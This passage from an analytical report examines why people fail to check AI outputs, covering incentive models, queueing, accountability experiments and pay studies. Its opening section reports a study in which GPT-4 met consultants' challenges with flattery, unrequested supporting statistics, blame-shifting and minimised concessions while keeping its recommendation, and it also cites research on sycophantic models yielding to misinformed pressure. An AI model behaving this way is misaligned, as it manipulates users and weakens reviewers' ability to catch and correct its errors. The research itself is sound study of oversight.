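A reviewer who doubts a language model's answer can question the model about it, which was impossible with a cockpit display. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did this, and called the result "persuasion bombing".

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange, including 4,339 prompts, and classified the rhetoric in the model's replies. They were interested in moments when a consultant tried to validate an answer by checking facts, pointing out an inconsistency or disagreeing.

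The replies tended to escalate in three stages. At first, the model added statistics and analysis that supported its original recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, notes that consultants had not requested much of this material. When a consultant pressed further, the model apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort and openness, but it kept the same recommendation. If the questioning continued, it combined claims to credibility, more logical argument and friendly language. In one apology, the model blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data. In others, it conceded an error, called it minor and returned to the same conclusion.

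Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a newsletter from a company that sells training in AI review, also gives 244 and adds that there were 132 validation attempts. The numbers would fit together if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them tried to validate an answer, though none of these accounts confirms this. The 4,339 prompts would then average about 18 per consultant, which is more plausible for one exercise than 60 each from 72 consultants.

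If it is right, the 72 made fewer than two attempts each on average. Unless single attempts often took several prompts, few conversations can have gone through all three stages. The newsletter's claim that the pattern held "without exception" therefore needs more support than a count of attempts.

The study documents how one model replied to sceptical professionals doing realistic work, which laboratory experiments with fixed answers can't do. It is much weaker evidence that the replies changed anyone's decision. The published accounts don't report how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation after challenging it, or compare these consultants with others who received a plain reply or none. Some of the escalation may also have been an ordinary response to the request, since many consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a reply to "why?" naturally contains more argument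 than the answer before it. If the model defended its correct statements as elaborately, the behaviour would look less like salesmanship, but it would be no more helpful for finding errors.

Lifshitz, one of the researchers, explained the model's behavior to Walsh by saying that systems like GPT-4 have a logic "designed for adoption and stickiness". The transcripts can't confirm this because they record only what the model wrote, not what its developer intended. A direct test of how the model's replies affect reviewers would give them the same wrong answer, randomly vary how the model responded to a challenge, and record what they finally approved.

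*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a related trial with 758 knowledge workers, also run with Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some consulting tasks and worsened it on others. Lifshitz, who worked on that trial too, writes that consultants who used AI to analyse brands and recommend a strategy did worse than those who didn't, but evaluators found the AI users' answers more persuasive. The consultant's manager, who reviews the work next, then receives a recommendation that is weaker even though it is better written.

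Models can also give in too easily. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that a team at the university assessed seven models and found that they gave way to misinformed pressure from users. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite research by Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to favour a user's opinion over the truth. These findings don't contradict the consultant study, since a model may hold to its conclusion in one kind of task and abandon it in another. But because of them, an examiner can't treat a retraction as proof of an error.

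Suppose the examiner challenged all 1,000 of the insurer's drafts, and the AI withdrew half of its 50 wrong decisions but only a tenth of its 950 right ones. The AI would be distinguishing wrong decisions from right ones fairly well, but it would still withdraw 95 correct decisions and 25 wrong ones, so about four out of five withdrawals would be mistakes. The other 25 wrong decisions would remain, perhaps with longer explanations than before.

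## When does checking the AI stop paying for the worker?

An examiner who approves a draft without opening the file may trust the AI too much, or may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Economists treat checking as a choice to spend effort for an uncertain reward, so they can calculate when a sensible worker would stop.

Suppose the insurer's AI gets a share p of its drafts wrong. Checking a draft costs the examiner c, in effort or in time that the quota requires for other claims. If the draft is wrong, a check reveals the error with probability q. Catching the error is worth L to the examiner, which includes any bonus, the blame they avoid and the satisfaction of getting a claim right. The average return on a check is p × q × L, so checking pays only if

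pqL > c

Let c be $0.20, which is half a minute at $24 an hour, and let q be 0.6.

| AI's error rate (p) | Checks needed per error caught, 1/(pq) | Value a caught error must have for the examiner, c/(pq) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | $3.33 |
| 2% | 83 | $16.67 |
| 0.5% | 333 | $66.67 |

Each check costs the same in every row and is equally likely to catch an error. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so the reward for catching one has to be higher for checking to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.5%, an examiner who checks all 100 drafts a day catches about one error every three days.

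L also depends on how likely someone is to notice a missed error. If one in five wrong refusals is discovered, and each discovery costs the examiner $50 in lost bonus, L is $10. Checking then pays when the AI is wrong 10% of the time but not when it is wrong 2% of the time.

The formula assumes that the examiner knows p and q, cares only about the average result, and either checks a draft fully or not at all. It also treats all drafts as equally risky, but when the AI signals doubt, it can show the examiner which drafts are riskier. In the earlier example, 40% of hedged drafts were wrong, so the examiner would check them if a caught error were worth at least $0.83. Only about 1% of the drafts without a hedge were wrong, so a caught error would need to be worth $30 for the examiner to check those.

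Finally, the formula assumes that checking never spoils a correct draft. If the AI's error rate is 0.5% and the examiner wrongly reverses 1% of the correct drafts they check, checking 1,000 drafts would fix three errors and create about ten. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overriding the AI as it becomes more accurate. If f is the probability that checking spoils a correct draft and F is the examiner's loss when it does, checking is worthwhile for the examiner only when pqL exceeds c + (1 − p)fF.

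### Paying for correct decisions

The insurer could try to raise L by paying a bonus for every correct decision. An examiner who never checks gets a decision right with probability 1 − p, and checking raises that by pq. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least c/(pq), the same amount as in the table. But the insurer would owe it on nearly every claim, because nearly every draft is right even without checking. At an error rate of 0.5%, the insurer would pay more than $6,600 a day to an examiner who catches one mistake every three days.

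Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may respond by delaying adopting the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The employer may do so even when a person and an AI together would produce the best result.

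Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate accuracy bonuses don't remove the problem. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Their more general theorem shows that the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme in which pay depends only on accuracy and never falls when a worker gets more answers right. Such schemes include random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, and comparisons with other workers' answers.

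The general theorem, however, sets a much lower floor on pay. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the floor rises with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, 1/p becomes 20 times as large but its logarithm only 2.3 times. The proof therefore shows that pay must eventually exceed any fixed limit as the error rate falls, but it doesn't show that every scheme becomes as expensive as a flat bonus.

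The result also depends on the assumption that payments can't be negative. A $66.67 fine for each wrong decision would motivate the examiner as strongly as a $66.67 bonus for each right one. Since an examiner who checked everything would still miss two errors in 1,000 drafts, the fines would average only about $0.13 per decision. Few people would accept a job on those terms, but the threat of dismissal works in a similar way. The theorem therefore applies more to bonuses than to blame. It also concerns only the part of L that comes from money, so a conscientious examiner may check even without a financial incentive. Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for catching seeded errors, because the employer decides how often those appear.

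### When the better judge still defers

A worker may accept an AI's answer even when they know that their own would be better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition for this. Let a be the AI's chance of being right and h the worker's chance if they solve the task alone, which takes effort worth λ. A correct decision earns the worker γ, and a wrong one costs them β. The two options are then worth, on average:

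- Accept the AI's answer: aγ − (1 − a)β
- Solve the task alone: hγ − (1 − h)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

a ≥ h − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct decision earns $0.50, a wrong one costs $1.50 and solving the task takes $0.20 of effort. The last term is then 0.20/2.00, or 0.10, so a worker who would solve the task correctly 95% of the time accepts the AI's answer if the AI is right at least 85% of the time. This is the checking formula with h − a in place of pq and γ + β in place of L. The worker has no false belief about the AI, so telling them how accurate it is would not change their decision.

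Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves on a separate screen. The standard group earned 6 pence for each correct classification. The other two groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. One group's bonus was 3 pence on any image, and the other's was 6 pence, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

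| | Standard pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed what participants chose, but it is less certain that they improved accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the two-point range in overall accuracy as highly significant, using a test that gave some participants more weight than others. But the standardised gain from the targeted bonus was only 0.09, and an ordinary comparison of groups of 60 would not distinguish an effect that small from chance.

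The fall in direct acceptance also overstates how independent participants became. They had already seen the AI's answer when they chose to solve an image, so they could enter the same answer and collect the bonus, and some said they did. Holstein and colleagues found such matches at a rate of 45% when every image carried the bonus, compared with 17% under standard pay. Not all of these answers were copied, because an honest answer also matches the AI's when both are right. But copying would help explain why, under the targeted bonus, accuracy rose on the images that suited the AI while direct acceptance of its answers there fell from 73% to 52%. An employer that rewarded overrides might likewise see its acceptance rate fall without getting much more independent judgment.

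The targeted bonus also slowed participants down. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct images per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. The most accurate group therefore got the fewest images right in five minutes, which would count against them under a quota.

### How a backlog changes what is worth checking

Time pressure has a further effect when work arrives continuously, because reviewing one task delays the others in the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait. The reviewer glances at a draft for warning signs, such as a vague citation or a missing calculation, and estimates the risk π that it contains an error. The model assigns a loss of K to a missed error and a loss of θ to each hour of review, which represents the delay to everything else in the queue.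 Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, with the easiest errors going first, so later minutes achieve less.

At the start, an hour of review would be worth κ × K × π. The reviewer therefore begins only if that exceeds θ, which means the estimated risk must be higher than

π* = θ/(κK)

A reviewer who starts checking a draft continues until the remaining risk falls to π*. This threshold determines both which drafts the reviewer accepts unread and how much risk remains in the ones they check.

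A busier team has a higher θ. In the model, waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 at 50% of capacity, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. Near full capacity, an extra minute spent on one draft delays the rest of the queue far more, so a draft has to look riskier before it is worth opening.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of arrivals, one of which contains more high-risk drafts. The riskier workload needs more review, which lengthens the queue and raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32. The threshold for review rises from a 10.6% risk of error to 32.9%, so a reviewer would check a draft with a 25% risk under the first workload but not under the second. The reviewer would still check a draft with a 60% risk under the second workload, but would spend about two-thirds less time on it than under the first.

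Missed errors can then add to the backlog. In another of the paper's examples, an AI-assisted task takes 51 minutes of human attention on average, compared with 60 by hand. But 15% of the AI-assisted tasks come back for repairs that average more than two hours. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, tasks wait longer with the AI than without it, because the occasional long repair delays every task queued behind it.

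These numbers are illustrative, and the model has not been fitted to a real office. It shows that a reviewer can let risky drafts through without being lazy or biased. If K counts all the harm from an error, the threshold is the best policy for a team of that size. The number of files examiners open then depends more on the insurer's staffing and quotas than on the examiners' attitudes.

### The recruiter experiment

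If a better AI gives workers less reason to check its output, a worse one might lead to better decisions. Susan Athey of Stanford and colleagues at the University of Toronto developed a theory along these lines. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes the concern that giving an AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation. Dell'Acqua later built a simpler model and tested it on professionals in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

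In the model, a recruiter can spend a fixed amount of effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. They do so only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. With a useless AI they always investigate and are always right, and with a perfect AI they never need to investigate. With an AI between these extremes, they sometimes follow a signal that is fairly convincing but wrong, so a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. The model makes this effect look stronger than it would usually be, because it assumes that effort guarantees the right answer.

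Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged $40.25, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. The first 12 résumés were practice, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 résumés and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

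| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each résumé with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate one, by about 11 seconds, although they didn't click on significantly more information. The evidence for an effect on their decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap on the confidence-weighted scale was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06), and part of it may reflect how sure recruiters felt rather than whom they chose.

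The checking formula gives a rough idea of why the time differed. If the $20 bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 résumés, each correct decision was worth about $0.62. A recruiter who caught every error would therefore gain at most about $0.09 per résumé from checking the 85% accurate AI, and $0.16 from checking the 75% accurate one. Eleven seconds at $40.25 an hour cost about $0.12, which is more than the first gain but less than the second.

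However, the larger problem in this experiment was under-reliance, and "falling asleep" is a misleading name for what happened with the 85% AI. Recruiters who accepted all its recommendations would have been right 85% of the time, but the actual recruiters were right 74% of the time, so their interventions made the results about ten points worse. Those with the almost perfect AI lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. Experienced recruiters gained less from the almost perfect AI than inexperienced ones did (11 points compared with 17), which Dell'Acqua attributes to their habit of thinking independently.

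The recruiters' 75% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the finding that they followed only 53% of the recommendations of an AI that was right 75% of the time. They would have had to catch about 95% of the AI's errors, which is unlikely for people who were right 72% of the time unaided. The measure of following may therefore differ from simple agreement about whom to interview.

Later research supports the prediction about effort better than the prediction about results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction.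 Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

Moehring also worked on a study of hundreds of radiologists, which Wharton describes. On average they did no better with an AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Moehring thinks a slightly weaker AI can sometimes make a better partner, but for a different reason from Dell'Acqua's. People tend to treat the AI's opinion as new evidence even when it rests on the same scan they have read. A weaker AI that used separate information could add something they didn't know. This may be a reason for an employer to choose a different AI, but not to make an existing one less accurate.

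### Optimal for whom?

In the early 2000s Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to research that treated every missed fault as a sign of complacency. An operator with several instruments to watch should look least often at the most reliable ones. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. On this view, researchers can call an operator complacent only if they show that the operator looked less often than the best schedule required.

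This is a strong objection to judging reviewers by a single missed error. If L is $10 and the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, an examiner who approves a wrong refusal without reading it has made the best available choice. The objection is weaker for Skitka's flight simulation, where the aided students seem to have gained little from watching the gauges less.

Moray's standard also requires the operator to know how reliable the system is, and a worker who never checks has no way to find out. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 0.5% to 10%. An examiner who still opens five files a day, at a cost of $1, will catch a first error after about three days on average, compared with more than two months between catches before the update. An examiner who opens none won't notice the change until complaints arrive. Occasional checks are therefore worth more than pqL, because they also show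 whether p has changed.

The best checking schedule for the worker may be a bad one for the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models their interests separately. The worker can do a task alone, delegate it to the AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Being right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

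With these figures, a worker who can't spot the AI's errors loses 1.4 units (10% of 14) by handing over the task, and will do so if the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units and gets back only 30% of the effort saved. If the AI's accuracy then improves to 70%, the worker's loss falls to 0.7 units. A worker whose effort cost is 1 unit now hands over work they used to do themselves, which leaves the employer 1 unit worse off than before the improvement. Workers who check well don't cause this loss, so the same AI can raise the value of one employee's work and lower another's. Once the AI is more accurate than the worker, handing over the task no longer reduces accuracy, and the worker's and employer's interests conflict only over checking.

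The people affected by a decision have their own stake in it. Suppose that catching a wrong refusal is worth $5 to the examiner, $40 to the insurer, which avoids a complaint, and $800 to the claimant. A check still costs $0.20 and finds 60% of errors.

| | Average gain from a check, AI wrong 2% of the time | Average gain from a check, AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | $0.06 | $0.015 |
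| Insurer | $0.48 | $0.12 |
| Claimant | $9.60 | $2.40 |

At an error rate of 2%, the insurer wants checks that the examiner has no reason to make, but better incentives could give the examiner a reason. At 0.5%, the insurer no longer wants the checks either, although each skipped check saves $0.20 and costs claimants $2.40 on average. If checking never spoiled a correct draft, it would be worthwhile for the examiner, insurer and claimants combined until the error rate fell to about 0.04%.

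The insurer could even lose money when an examiner catches a wrong refusal, because it would have kept the $800 if the claimant never appealed. Catching a wrong payment saves the insurer money. An insurer that counted only its own money would therefore want examiners to check payments closely and refusals hardly at all.

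## Does it matter whether workers answer for speed or for accuracy?

The insurance examiner's supervisor could ask "Why did you finish only 80 claims today?" or "Why did you refuse this claim when the receipt was on page nine?" Both questions hold the examiner accountable, but expecting the first gives the examiner a reason to leave files closed, while expecting the second gives a reason to open them. In the checking formula, the first question raises the penalty for spending time on a check, and the second raises the value of catching an error.

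### The accountability experiment of 2000

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared accountability for speed with accountability for accuracy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They divided 181 students, none of them pilots, into five groups and had them complete a simulated flight with an automated aid. One group was not held accountable for its performance. Students in the other four expected to justify their overall performance, accuracy, speed, or performance on a separate tracking task, depending on the group.

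Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Those held accountable for speed or tracking cross-checked the automated aid less than students who weren't held accountable for anything.

So accountability protected against automation bias only when it covered the work that the aid was helping with. The tracking result is the more surprising of the two, because nobody had told those students to hurry and they only had something else to justify. An examiner whose bonus depends on being polite on the phone might similarly neglect to check the AI's drafts, even without a quota.

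Counting omission and commission errors doesn't show whether the more careful students also ignored more of the aid's correct directives, which would have offset some of the benefit.

Scholars reviewing this research have objected that goal-setting, rather than accountability, may explain the results. People who are told they will answer for accuracy also learn that accuracy is the goal, and they may pursue it even if they don't expect to be questioned afterwards. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a group with the same goal and nobody to answer to. The students who answered for overall performance provide only a partial test. They improved without a narrow target, but doing well overall is also a goal, and it includes watching the instruments.

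The objection matters to an employer because setting goals is easier than questioning workers about their decisions. If goals explain most of the effect, the insurer could get examiners to check more by telling them that accuracy comes before speed, without asking them about individual claims. But examiners would have to believe this, and they would have reason to doubt it while they had a quota of 100 decisions a day.

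### Imposed and felt accountability

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in flight scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. Unlike with the students, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers looked afterwards at how accountable the pilots said they felt, those who felt answerable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

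One possible reason for the difference is that pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so an experimenter's demand for an explanation adds little, while students in a laboratory start with almost nothing to answer for. It's also possible that imposed accountability had a modest effect on the pilots that the study could not detect.

The finding about felt accountability doesn't establish that feeling responsible makes pilots check more. The researchers could not assign pilots to feel responsible, and conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel responsible and to check more. Some pilots might also have felt more responsible in retrospect because they had caught the errors. An earlier paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), described parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, and in both groups people who felt more accountable verified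 the automation more. The association therefore isn't limited to one kind of participant, but it doesn't show that an employer can make workers feel accountable by having them sign a form.

A later experiment with students again found a benefit from imposed accountability. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* describes 52 undergraduates who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when they were held accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people catch more of an aid's mistakes. But if the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 students, and finding no difference between groups that small is weak evidence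 that accountability removed it.

### Paying for accuracy

Employers use money more often than interviews. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value described as correct "according to the AI", though the researchers had written the values and planted the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the values were wrong. Half the workers learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 everyone earned.

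The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many AI values people corrected. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, and the pay rates support this. Workers spent a little over nine minutes on the ten tables, earning about 21 pence a minute. If careful checking raised someone's chance of the bonus from 10% to 20%, it would add 7.5 pence to their expected earnings, or about 20 seconds' pay. The fixed fee also rewarded speed, because a worker who finished in half the time doubled their hourly earnings.

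The researchers' other explanation is that workers were already doing their best. They corrected 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. A larger bonus might have made them check the table more carefully, but it wouldn't have taught them the rules.

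Pay had a better chance to work in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Across three experiments, participants tried to solve seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot on most or all of the puzzles, and hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some and the tempting wrong one on others. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In their first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

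The third experiment had 450 online participants. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each correct answer. This group also learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot's answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
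| Solved when the chatbot's answer was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers overridden, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants with pay and feedback overrode twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. This is better than becoming more suspicious of every answer, which would have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. But they still followed wrong answers 58% of the time.

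The first row suggests how they improved. People with pay and feedback also solved far more puzzles without the chatbot, so they were probably working the problems out, which let them see when the chatbot was wrong. But they still solved 19 percentage points fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with 12 points fewer in the control group. The gap was larger because pay and feedback improved people's results without the chatbot more than their results when it was wrong.

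The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same people received both. Feedback might have mattered more. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so anyone who kept accepting its answers would soon see "incorrect". If the insurer's AI were wrong 0.5% of the time, an examiner who accepted every draft would see "correct" after 199 decisions out of 200, and would learn from the same feedback to stop checking. To give that feedback, the insurer would also need to know the right answer to every claim, and if it did, it would have little need for the examiner.

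### The cost of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject the AI's value. Some people only had to mark it as incorrect. Others also had to type in the right number, so agreeing with the AI was quicker. As the researchers expected, the second group made fewer corrections.

The extra step discouraged both needed and needless corrections. The paper presents this as a danger because workers who faced it let more of the AI's errors through. But they also changed fewer values that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the researchers found no difference after adjusting for workers' characteristics.

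More than half of the AI's values were wrong in this experiment, so needless corrections carried relatively little weight in the results. Suppose that requiring an examiner to write a paragraph before overriding a draft cuts both needed and needless overrides by a tenth. If the examiner had been correcting 30 wrong drafts and spoiling 60 right ones out of 1,000, the requirement would let three more errors through and save six correct decisions. The insurer's accuracy would rise, although three more claimants would be wrongly refused. If the examiner had been spoiling only ten right drafts, accuracy would fall.

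Requiring examiners to justify overrides isn't the same as holding them accountable for accuracy, because they can avoid giving reasons by approving the AI's draft. To make the two choices equally demanding, the insurer would also have to ask for reasons when examiners approve a draft, which would leave them less time to meet the quota.

### Running out of time

Time limits keep workers from checking the AI's advice, even if they want to, while accountability for speed removes their reason to check. Two recent studies tested time limits, and neither found that people followed wrong advice more often with a time limit.

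In their second experiment, with 485 participants, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each puzzle and others unlimited time. The limit made people worse at solving puzzles without the chatbot (32.6% correct, compared with 46.9%), but it did not make them consult the chatbot more. When they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67.4%, compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time to read or enter them. This drop points towards under-reliance, though Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure affected right and wrong advice differently.

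Under time pressure, accuracy fell by more than 17 percentage points among people who rarely or never used the chatbot. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy fell by about nine points when the chatbot was right and about eight when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI can cushion the effect of time pressure. That is plausible, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the chatbot was wrong, its regular users' accuracy also had little room to fall, since they solved only 20.4% of those puzzles without a time limit and 12.1% with one.

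*Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They worked alone first and with AI advice two weeks later, and each time half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice reversed a correct judgment in 38 cases, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

When experts did abandon a right judgment for a wrong one, their estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the estimates varied widely and each condition had only 19 such cases, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

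There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI overall when there was a countdown. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. This greater reliance did not necessarily make their work worse, since moving towards the AI's estimate helps when the AI is right. With AI advice, the average error across all images was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. When the experts had no advice, the error rose from 13.6 points without the countdown to 15.3 with it.

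The two-week gap also makes the count of 38 less reliable. An expert who estimates the same image twice may give two different answers without any advice, and some of these pairs will fall on opposite sides of the study's 25% threshold. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Neither study is good evidence that a quota is harmless. Participants in both had a fixed time for each item and gained nothing from finishing early, whereas an examiner with 100 claims to finish can spend every minute saved on one file on another. *Stuck on Suggestions* likewise notes that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. The students in the 2000 experiment who had to answer for their speed are a closer match to workers under a quota. They checked less, even though they faced the same flight and instruments as everyone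 else.

### Answering for the result or for the method

An insurer that wants accuracy can judge examiners by whether their decisions were right (outcome accountability) or by how they reached them (process accountability). Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because they worry that answering for results makes people anxious and less willing to think a problem through. But most of their experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known best practices.

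In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had 1,850 volunteers forecast political events for ten months without an AI. The volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, or both equally.

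Half of the score for method came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to relevant news. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for each group's pooled forecasts and how often a group's written comments led another forecaster to revise a prediction.

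| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Comment views that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method. Among individual forecasters, the two groups did about equally well on early-season questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. This pattern would be expected if that group was learning from its results, and a one-session experiment would not have shown it.

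People who answered for method wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers revised their forecasts after seeing a comment, the forecasts improved 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from. People who answered for both method and accuracy kept most of the benefits of each, and individually they were not significantly less accurate than those who answered for accuracy alone.

Chang and colleagues also compared accountability for accuracy with no accountability, using forecasters on a separate platform. The pooled scores were 0.28 with accountability for accuracy and 0.41 with none, a much larger gap than the one between accuracy and method. But the researchers warn that the two groups were not well matched, and the forecasters without accountability received neither training nor feedback. Training made no detectable difference among people who answered for accuracy, so it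 probably doesn't explain the gap, but the lack of feedback might.

The most useful finding for an employer is that forecasters who reported following the guidelines more were more accurate in every group, yet those scored on good method were less accurate than those who answered for results. Rewarding a habit that accompanies good work may therefore not produce good work. If the insurer noticed that its best examiners open the most files and started scoring everyone on files opened, examiners could raise their scores by clicking. The life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues also showed that people can open every reading they need and still miss the information in it. Time spent is no safer as a measure. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent on the whole task and accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better after adjusting for other characteristics.

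Forecasting suits outcome accountability unusually well, because every question in the tournament eventually had a clear answer and forecasters learned their results about three times a month. An examiner may never hear about a wrong refusal if the claimant doesn't appeal. The insurer could recheck a random sample of decisions, but if the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, 200 rechecked claims would contain about one AI error, which is far too few to tell a careful examiner from one who approves everything the AI decides. With an AI that accurate, the insurer has to judge how examiners reach their decisions, plant errors for them to catch, or accept that it doesn't know which examiners are checking the AI's work.

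### From students and online workers to employees

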